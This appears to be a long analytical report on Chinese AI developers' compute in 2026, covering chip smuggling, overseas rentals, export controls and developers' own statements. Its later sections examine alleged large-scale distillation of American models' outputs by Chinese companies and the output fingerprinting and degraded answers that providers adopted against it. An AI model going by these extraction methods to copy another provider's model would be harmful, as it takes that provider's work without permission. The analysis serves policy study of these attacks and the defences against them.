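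Smuggling appears to have continued on a large scale in 2026. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced active routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say, based on their data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. One smuggling case gives a rough way to convert this into chips for comparison with the other estimates. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in that case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts their chips as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be at most about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. That could be well above Epoch AI's upper bound, though the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year.

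The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it goes first. Ordinary servers explain some of the difference, but the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the case above, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as Epoch AI's total for all earlier years.

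**Rented chips** are the most uncertain part. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mainly a ByteDance cluster at Oracle's data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and allowed for undiscovered rentals. American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing goes to Chinese customers. King (2026) calculates that even a modest share could increase China's compute by more than 60% (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

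Long-distance communication delays seem unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites them as a reason for doubt. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so the developer's distance from them hardly matters. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad could be a greater obstacle, but they matter little for training on mathematics and programming problems.

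Rented chips make up about 36% of ChinaTalk's total, so Chinese developers could lose at most that share if the November rule ended all overseas rentals. The real loss should be smaller, because the rule exempts recommender systems and small rentals, and BIS may grant some licences. The rule does not cover restricted chips already in China. Grunewald reports that, according to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, although Moonshot disputes this.

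China's share of the world's compute has probably fallen since ChinaTalk's estimate. American companies will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s in 2026, according to Institute for Progress figures cited by Feith for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. That is around 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or more than three-quarters of all the chips counted so far. To keep its share, China would have to gain about 2.2 million. Huawei is expected to make 140,000 to 360,000, according to the same source. Adding Grunewald's 40,000 H200s and 620,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to between 0.8 and 1 million. Other Chinese chipmakers and new overseas rentals would have to supply more than a million to close the gap.

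### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

Prices are good evidence that the controls make chips scarcer. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one broker apparently sold about $50 million worth for $103 million. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. Buyers would be unlikely to pay these premiums and risk going without Nvidia's technical support if they could get equally good chips from Huawei.

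The largest Chinese training runs are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Luong estimates that Grok 4's training used 33 times as much compute as that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. She also cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. A different estimate puts China's investment that year as high as $98 billion. The investment gap is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because Chinese companies might have spent less even without them.

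Critics of the controls argue that they create a protected market for Chinese chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that the restrictions could lead SMIC, China's largest chip factory, to double its output, and Huawei to compensate for older manufacturing with better packaging. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a silicon disc from which a factory cuts dozens of large chips. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei's Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year.

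However, Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which US rules also restrict. This shortage may explain why the forecast for its output is so low. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Huawei made around 350,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2024 and 2025. The top of the Institute for Progress range for 2026 is barely higher, even though SMIC was expected to expand its capacity by a third that year. The controls may therefore have encouraged China to make processors while limiting how many it can turn into finished chips.

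It is also hard to know how much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking is due to the controls. China was subsidising the industry long before October 2022, and its government can protect domestic chipmakers whether or not the US restricts exports. In 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the H20, which Chinese developers had been buying in large numbers. After the US relaxed its rules on the H200, only 4% of the permitted chips came in, which suggests that the American rules were not the only obstacle.

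The other claim, made by Brookings, is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Luong writes that compute constraints drive experiments with alternatives to scaling, and several of the resulting methods are now standard across the industry. DeepSeek did design its software around the H800's slow links, but this shows only that engineers adapt to the chips they have. With more chips, they could have tested more ideas and might have found other improvements. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or a response to necessity.

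The controls have very probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers so far, since a million H200s would have added more than twice the computing power that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. The argument about domestic chips applies mainly to later years and depends on how soon Chinese companies can make enough fast memory. Even then, developers would have to move their training to Huawei's software. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, reports that Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training at home and serving customers from abroad. That would put more of their reinforcement learning on whatever chips they already have in China.

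## What Chinese developers say limits them

The people who train Chinese models know best what they give up when they run short of chips, which estimates of China's total computing power can't show. Several have talked about it in public or had their remarks leaked. Most say they need more chips, usually for pretraining, research or serving customers. When they talk about reinforcement learning itself, they mention data and training environments at least as often as chips.

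The best-known complaint came in July 2024, half a year before R1, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business publication that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on exports of advanced chips were. An English version of the interview appears in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The company had no outside investors at the time. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that it has since raised $7 billion in a first funding round, which closed in June 2026. Within weeks it was seeking more, partly to pay for more computing capacity, so money had evidently become a concern as well.

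### Customers and research compete for chips

At a summit held by Tsinghua University and Z.ai in Beijing on 10 January 2026, a panel moderator asked four researchers how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In ChinaTalk's abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the most detailed answer about chips.

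Lin said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his side used the vast majority of its compute just to meet delivery requirements. He put the chance of a Chinese company leading at 20% and called even that very optimistic. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), which follows a Bloomberg report, gives the figure as less than 20%.

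As a comparison between countries, Lin's ratio looks too high. If China had 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, the United States could have had at most about six times as many. Using ChinaTalk's lowest estimate for China, that maximum would be ten. A gap of 10 to 100 times is more plausible between individual companies, because many Chinese developers share the country's chips.

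Lin's remark about delivery doesn't apply to every developer either. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that about 70% of their compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research. But Lin said in his own talk at the summit that much of his team's work was closely tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers, whose needs are very diverse. He didn't define delivery, which may include building models that Alibaba had promised as well as running them.

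Where serving customers does take most of a Chinese company's chips, the gap in research compute is larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese company uses a fifth of its own. The American company then has 25 times as many chips for research.

Serving customers competes for chips with reinforcement learning in particular, because answering a customer and generating a training attempt are the same kind of work for a chip. A developer that needs more chips for its customers has fewer for training attempts. DeepSeek's warning about V4's throughput suggests that it was also short of chips for serving customers.

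### Chips for pretraining and experiments

Nathan Lambert, an American post-training researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026. He names Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meituan and Xiaomi among his hosts, but not DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he calls Nvidia's chips the gold standard for training and writes that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it". He adds that the companies would obviously buy more if they could.

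Lambert's hosts spoke well of Huawei's chips and other accelerators for inference, and many had access to Huawei's. The shortage he describes is therefore mainly of training chips. Using Huawei's chips to serve customers could ease it by freeing Nvidia chips for training. Lambert doesn't say whether his hosts wanted the chips for pretraining or reinforcement learning, or how the shortage ranks against their other problems.

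The developers' technical reports are more specific. In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute. DeepSeek said it planned to scale up pretraining, and V4-Pro's pretraining used about three times as much compute as V3's, so the company evidently got enough chips to carry out at least part of that plan. DeepSeek also complained in the V3.2 report about post-training compute, which includes compute for reinforcement learning. Moonshot's complaint about model size mainly concerns pretraining.

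Developers have said less about limits on their experiments. Lin recalled at the summit that the Qwen team, in its early days, tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion. But well-funded developers also test ideas on small models, so this is weak evidence of a shortage. His comparison with OpenAI's research compute is stronger evidence, although he gave no figures for his own team.

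Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was quite high, and said compute might ultimately become the bottleneck. In that case, he said, China would need to make more advanced chips, which depends especially on lithography (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), and develop better software for them.

### What reinforcement learning lacks

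Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), a second translation of the panel, includes a remark by Lin that is missing from ChinaTalk's shorter version. He said that reinforcement learning was still in its early days, that nobody had fully scaled up its compute, and that the world had not yet solved its infrastructure bottleneck. This is the panel's clearest link between reinforcement learning and a lack of compute, but Lin was describing a worldwide problem.

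Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, expected less from scaling. He said that aggressive reinforcement learning still brought returns, "but not that much", and proposed measuring how much intelligence developers gain per unit of investment. His company's later results don't fit his view of scaling very well, since GLM-5.3 improved a good deal after Z.ai scaled up its reinforcement learning and environments.

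Tang's example suggests why the environments mattered. After Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that it couldn't write a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Z.ai responded by collecting many programming environments for reinforcement learning and adding some supervised examples. More attempts at the problems Z.ai already had might not have taught the model to build a whole game.

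Chinese developers can't easily buy such environments. Lambert had heard that American companies paid more than $10 million for single environments, and he asked Chinese companies whether they bought the same ones or had domestic suppliers. They told him that the Chinese data industry was of relatively poor quality and that building environments themselves was often better. Their researchers spend a meaningful amount of time on this, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labelling teams. The cheaper Chinese suppliers that Kourabi and Patel had expected in January had apparently not solved the problem by spring.

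The strongest statement that chips are not the limit comes from Liang, if a leaked transcript is genuine. The transcript, which began to circulate in July 2026, records a meeting with investors during DeepSeek's first funding round. Momentum Works (2026) translated part of it. An investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training, since Anthropic and OpenAI spent so much. Liang answered that the gap was mainly in high-quality data annotation, where the bottleneck was time. He said DeepSeek could already expand this work as fast as possible, and that money and "cards" (chips) did not limit the pace. American companies had started earlier, he said, with more capital and chips. Chinese companies had been working on annotation seriously for only about half a year, and he expected Chinese companies to have the problem fairly well in hand within another year.

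Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He added that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert annotation as American companies, because it costs as much in China as in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in another answer that money made little difference, but he didn't blame a lack of chips in either answer.

He didn't say what the researchers were labelling. They may have been writing solutions, judging answers, or preparing problems that a program can check. A stronger model could do some of this work, so a developer that lost access to one might need its researchers to do it instead, and extra chips would only partly help.

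Liang also seems to have acknowledged a chip shortage at the same meeting. Fan and Li cite reports in Chinese media that he spoke about relying on Nvidia chips and about China's persistent lag behind the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leaked minutes put Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek at 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

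On paper, 16,000 Ascend 950s can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 8,000 H800s, nearly 16 times the number that R1-Zero's run used. At the same utilisation, they could do all the reinforcement learning in the speculative estimate for Kimi K3 in two weeks. No outside developer has shown that they would reach that utilisation, and DeepSeek needs chips for much other work. Still, an allocation this large makes it plausible that DeepSeek's post-training was held up by a lack of data rather than chips.

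### Talent and better methods

Few speakers complained of a lack of talent. Liang told investors that any shortage of AI talent was temporary. Wang Qian, a company founder, made a similar point in a discussion on the state broadcaster CCTV, translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. He said most people now accept that China is level with the United States in talent and frontier research, although gaps remain in computing power and semiconductors.

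Yao said that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. He said they can usually work out within months how to do something that others have proved possible, but too few of them will bet on an unproven idea, and he thought this might be the core issue. Lambert also saw the companies as ideal fast followers, and some of the technical leaders he met doubted that the research culture would change soon. If they are right, more chips would help Chinese developers catch up more than they would help them lead.

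Several speakers thought that better methods could make up for some of the missing chips. Lin said that rich developers sometimes used chips for training that turned out to be useless, while poor ones had to optimise their algorithms and infrastructure together. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, told the same summit that a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) had doubled the value of each training token. He said that a new form of attention was 6 to 10 times as fast as the standard one.

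Lin regretted missing one such opportunity. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether language models would still use the Transformer, their standard design, in three years, the time the team needed to bring out a chip. He wouldn't commit to an answer, and the design did not change.

DeepSeek's smaller models have improved quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a competitive programming rating of 3,471, against 3,348 for V4-Pro, the larger model of the previous version. On Deep-SWE, a test of software engineering, the new model solved 74.2% of tasks, up from 54.4% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. It's unclear from these scores how much of the gain came from better design and how much from more training, so they don't show that DeepSeek used fewer chips.

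Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, went further, telling programming-contest participants in November 2025 to expect an oversupply of computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). His company sells chips. He was also talking about the future, so his prediction doesn't contradict what Lin said about the present.

### How far to trust the speakers

The speakers had different audiences and different reasons to play a shortage up or down:

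| Speaker | Date and audience | What the speaker called short | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, DeepSeek | July 2024, Chinese press | Advanced chips | Explaining a lag behind American companies |
| Ren, Huawei | November 2025, programming contestants | Nothing | Selling chips |
| Lin, Alibaba | January 2026, Beijing summit | Compute for research | Persuading Beijing to allow chip imports |
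| Tang, Z.ai | January 2026, Beijing summit | Efficient ways to improve models | Support for companies like his own |
| Yao, Tencent | January 2026, Beijing summit | Researchers willing to take risks, possibly chips | Support for chipmaking and research |
| Staff at several developers | Spring 2026, talks with Lambert | Nvidia chips, good environments | Making a good impression on a visitor |
| Liang, DeepSeek (unconfirmed) | First half of 2026, investors | Annotated data and time | Reassuring investors about chips |

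Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst's suggestion that the speakers at the summit were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200. The timing fits, since Washington had decided to permit the sales a month earlier and Beijing had not yet approved the imports. The moderator also ended the panel with an appeal for more compute.

Chinese executives also had reasons to play down the effect of the controls. One who wanted Washington to lift them would do better to call them ineffective, since complaints about chips encourage the controls' supporters. Tang also had a reason to sound confident, because Z.ai had listed its shares that week. He nevertheless told the audience that the gap with American models might still be widening, since most of those models are closed and comparing only open models makes China look stronger than it is.

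Liang's reported remarks need more caution. Bloomberg hasn't verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions. But Fan and Li's sources say that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments, which suggests that at least some of them were real. He had a reason to play down the chip problem, because investors asked most about training on Chinese chips. His remark that more money wouldn't speed up the work and his admission about noncompliant chips are more credible, because the first gains little for a founder raising money and the second could get his company into trouble.

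Lambert's hosts often spoke to him off the record and had less to gain from any particular answer. But a reader who claimed to work for one of the companies commented under the article that rivalry between Chinese developers was real, and that Lambert might have missed it because people didn't want to show it to a visitor. His hosts could have been just as guarded about how they trained their models.

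Despite these motives, the testimony makes it very likely that more Nvidia chips would help. Developers said so publicly and told Lambert the same in private, and buyers' willingness to pay twice the normal price for smuggled chips supports their claim. The shortage probably also differs between companies. Alibaba's researchers had to share chips with a large cloud business, while DeepSeek, if the transcript is right, had other ways to get them.

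The testimony is much weaker evidence on whether chips matter more than access to a teacher model. None of these speakers named the loss of American models' outputs as a problem, but doing so would have come close to admitting that their companies had trained on them. Their silence is therefore no evidence that the outputs were unimportant. They also spoke before the rule of November 2026 restricted rented chips, so a developer that was waiting for annotated data in the spring may be waiting for chips now.

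## Evidence that Chinese reasoning models were trained on American model outputs

Chinese developers say their reasoning models came largely from reinforcement learning. If those models also learned from American ones, their low budgets understate the resources needed to train without a teacher. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from OpenAI's o3-mini, illustrates the possible error. If Microsoft had kept that teacher secret, the model's very short reinforcement learning run would have looked like proof that the method needs almost no compute.

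### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI made the first prominent accusation, that DeepSeek had taken its models' hidden reasoning traces, according to Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

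Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models (an exchange is one request and its answer) to three developers. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, evidently because it wanted a stronger teacher.

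Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports a much larger total of about 190 million exchanges by five companies, including 151 million by Alibaba between May and July. Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's written-out reasoning into supervised examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Outsiders can't check these counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls. But apart from the accused, only Anthropic can see the requests, and their form often shows what they were for. Anthropic can't as easily tell what Alibaba did with the answers, and it doesn't explain how it linked them to particular Qwen versions.

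### The government's case

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

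The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is at the core of the models' ability. This is a weak argument, because a company can send a rival's model millions of requests and still get most of its model's ability from its own training. Supporting the claim would require knowing how much worse the models would have been without distillation.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure covers only accelerator time, so it would leave out data costs from any source.

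The advisory's details implicate R1 less than its summary does. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. Some came out after mid-2025, when the distillation ended according to the advisory. The agencies may mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the published budget is for the original R1. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024, is not on the list.

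The advisory accuses DeepSeek of targeting reasoning, but most of the specific skills it lists are ones such as legal work, question answering and creative writing. About 200,000 of R1's 800,000 supervised examples were of this general kind. If some of those came from American models, R1's budget would still be a fair guide to what its reasoning training required.

The White House had made a more specific accusation in July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Chow (2026) noted in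 *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs.

The claim about chips has some independent support, because the traces that Unemployment Labs found in K3's weights point to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The claim about Fable has less support. The September advisory repeats it, but Anthropic reported that month that Moonshot's campaign targeted Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The only distillation case involving Fable that Anthropic describes is an abandoned attempt by Z.ai to obtain cybersecurity skills.

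### The replies

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to Kratsios by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Two weeks is far too short for K3's pretraining but long enough for a supervised stage. At the speed DeepSeek achieved in V3's pretraining, training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on as many worked examples as R1 had would take about 5,400 H800-hours, or less than half a day on 512 chips. Moonshot would then have had to fit any further reinforcement learning and testing into the remaining days. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably came too late to have mattered for K3. The dates do not rebut the accusation about Opus,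 however, because Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July.

Moonshot credits K3's progress to its size and design, and some of the researchers Shen quotes also pointed to the model's technical innovations. These explanations are compatible with distillation, because a developer can improve its architecture and also use a teacher model.

DeepSeek responds in *DeepSeek-R1* that the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages. It says it produced R1's roughly 600,000 worked reasoning examples by having an earlier version of R1 attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts.

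Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to supervised training on Claude's outputs. But a model could also learn to do this from web pages that quote Claude, which makes this popular kind of evidence less useful.

The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended distillation, though its statements are not evidence of how any particular model was made. Its Commerce Ministry rejected the claim about K3 and argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).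 The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press's Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

### What each use of a teacher saves

Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using Claude to write solutions for supervised training, to grade other models' answers and to write problems for reinforcement learning. Each use affects a different part of the compute budget, which depends on the number of problems per step, rollouts per problem, tokens per rollout and training steps.

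Worked solutions mainly reduce the number of training steps and the number of rollouts per problem, because a model trained on them succeeds more often from the start. If its success rate on a hard set of problems rises from 1% to 10%, it needs about a tenth as many attempts to get a group it can learn from. Worked solutions don't shorten the rollouts, and may lengthen them if the teacher's solutions are long.

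Lambert considers this the most important use, especially when a developer moves into a new field. His example is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A developer could collect problems, get a frontier model's solutions and train on those first. He adds that a lot of work would remain, including extensive reinforcement learning, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

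**Grading** does not directly reduce any of the four terms. For mathematics and code, a program checks the answers and needs little or no accelerator time. Where only a model can judge the answer, a grader as large as the student adds at least 2 operations per parameter for every token it reads, on top of the usual 10. Using someone else's model would save about a sixth of the compute, or more if the grader reasons at length. A good grader may matter more because it allows reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check.

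DeepSeek's exchanges in Anthropic's February count included such grading. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had been grades, they would have equaled only 3% of the number of attempts in R1-Zero's run. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders throughout a run, because it would cost too much and the benefit is uncertain.

**Writing problems** supplies the training problems and reduces the chips and staff time needed to prepare them beforehand. It also doesn't reduce the compute needed for a run of a given size. Anthropic says some developers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks. That is a small number of exchanges, but R1's reinforcement learning used only about 80,000 reasoning problems. In the agent experiments described earlier, more varied environments helped more than extra attempts, so a few thousand well-made tasks could be more useful than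 billions of tokens of solutions.

A developer can do some of this work with its own models. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition programming problems without their official test cases, and had its older V2.5 model write programs to generate new tests. It then discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept the tests that wrong solutions failed.

Z.ai, by contrast, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, according to Anthropic. Z.ai presented the comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as close to a controlled experiment on scaling up environments and reinforcement learning, but if Claude helped make the new environments, part of the improvement came from access to a teacher model.

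### The exchanges in tokens

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The advisory's phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests an average closer to 1,000, if taken literally. The table applies these lengths to Anthropic's September counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
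|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 0.4 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion |
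| Total | | 190 million | 190 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

R1-Zero generated between 21 billion and 59 billion tokens in its whole training run. The five companies exchanged 4 to 110 times as much text with Claude, using the middle estimate of 43 billion tokens for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude over two weeks in July would come to between a quarter of R1-Zero's total and seven times that total.

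The lower figures are probably closer to the amount of new text. When a model works as an agent, each request usually includes everything that came before it. If an agent adds 500 tokens in each of 50 exchanges, the finished record has 25,000 tokens, but the exchanges add up to about 640,000 because earlier text is counted again each time. The average exchange would be about 12,750 tokens long, well within Lambert's range, although only 500 of those tokens would be new.

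Much of the text also never became training data. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer requests from their own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept at least some of these.

Even so, the volume was ample for supervised training. R1's worked examples came to 4.3 billion tokens, and Lambert mentions a supervised set of 20 billion for the open model Olmo 3. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot alone could have collected as many tokens as Olmo 3's set in three months if it had kept everything. Anthropic says fewer exchanges produced significant gains in its own research, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

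The comparison can't show that the exchanges replaced reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which Lambert points out another model can't supply. A token of Claude's solution is therefore not interchangeable with a token of R1-Zero's attempt. One good solution may save the model being trained a hundred failed attempts at a hard problem, or it may add nothing because that model could already solve the problem.

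If all 1.9 trillion tokens in the middle column were new text from the teacher, a model of V3's size would need about 790,000 H800-hours to generate as much at 5% utilisation, or 16 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Lambert describes paid access to models as a way for companies with more money than they can spend on chips to get more compute. On these numbers, though, having Claude generate the text saved a modest amount of compute for companies of this size. If Claude's answers were worth getting, it was probably because they were better than the companies' own models could have produced.

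Distillation also uses the developer's own chips, so Anthropic argues that export controls limit it too. At V3's pretraining speed, training a model of V3's size once through Alibaba's 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 270,000 H800-hours, as much as MiniMax-M1's whole reinforcement learning run. But a training set the size of R1's would take only about 2,000 H800-hours, so the controls would do little to stop a developer that chose its examples carefully.

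### How much the teacher contributed

After the February disclosure, Lambert wrote that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese developers' post-training. After K3's release, he wrote that distillation's effect was shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Interconnect, a separate newsletter, also argues that not every Chinese developer needs distillation.

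Lambert's case is strongest for DeepSeek's early use of Claude. He expected the 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4, which came out in April 2026. But Anthropic later counted 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July. Those came too late to help V4, though they may help its successors. DeepSeek would probably not have increased its use of Claude so much if it thought distillation was of little use, unless most of the exchanges served its customers.

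SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate the contribution of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. On the Epoch AI index it uses, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025 and about 9 points behind that November. The gap therefore widened while, according to the agencies, the distillation campaigns were already under way, though it might have widened further without them. K3 later scored 158, against 163 for Fable 5.

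### Which budgets are clean

A clean budget needs a published amount of compute and a training process with no stage where an outside teacher could have contributed. R1-Zero comes closest:

| Model | Evidence about an outside teacher | What its budget says about teacher-free cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No supervised stage, but AI-written web text in the base model | Good evidence |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek says its own models wrote the reasoning examples; OpenAI disputes this | Good evidence if DeepSeek is right |
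| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax doesn't say who wrote the worked solutions | Possibly too low |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Own specialists, but the agencies allege distillation for the V3 line | Possibly too low |
| Kimi K3 | Anthropic reports large-scale use of Claude shortly before release | Probably too low, and only a speculative estimate |

R1-Zero's 101,000 H800-hours are a fair guide to how much compute a developer without access to American models would need for reinforcement learning on similar problems. The figure would be misleading only if DeepSeek misdescribed the run or included a teacher's solutions in the pretraining data without disclosing it. DeepSeek admits that the data contains AI-written text, but this is less of a problem because such a developer could crawl the same pages.

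Those problems were short, though, and most of the accusations from 2026 concern software engineering and other long agent tasks. For these tasks, no Chinese developer has published a complete compute budget for a model that isn't suspected of training on American outputs. ScaleRL is not a substitute, because its runs were mostly on mathematics and began with supervised training on reasoning traces. Training a modern agent model without a teacher could therefore take far more compute than any Chinese developer has reported so far.

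## What happened when outputs and chips were both restricted in 2026

From September 2026, American companies made their models much harder to distil, and on 19 November the United States restricted the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. For about ten weeks, model outputs were becoming scarcer while rented chips were still available. This is the closest thing yet to a test of how much Chinese developers depend on each, but it is a rough one because some developers reportedly found a new teacher model within weeks, and most of the evidence about delays is forecasts from unnamed sources in news reports.

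### New safeguards and a new teacher

In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the investor Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had complained about distillation for months but began policing it far more aggressively in September. He says Chinese researchers have noticed that OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious.

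Such a fingerprint is usually a slight preference for certain words, too weak for a reader to notice but detectable across a large body of text. It doesn't stop a developer from training on the text, but it could help prove later that the developer did. Weaker answers do more direct harm. On mathematics and code, a developer can run a checker and discard wrong solutions, so it mainly has to make extra requests. It can't do this when it uses the American model to grade work that no program can check.

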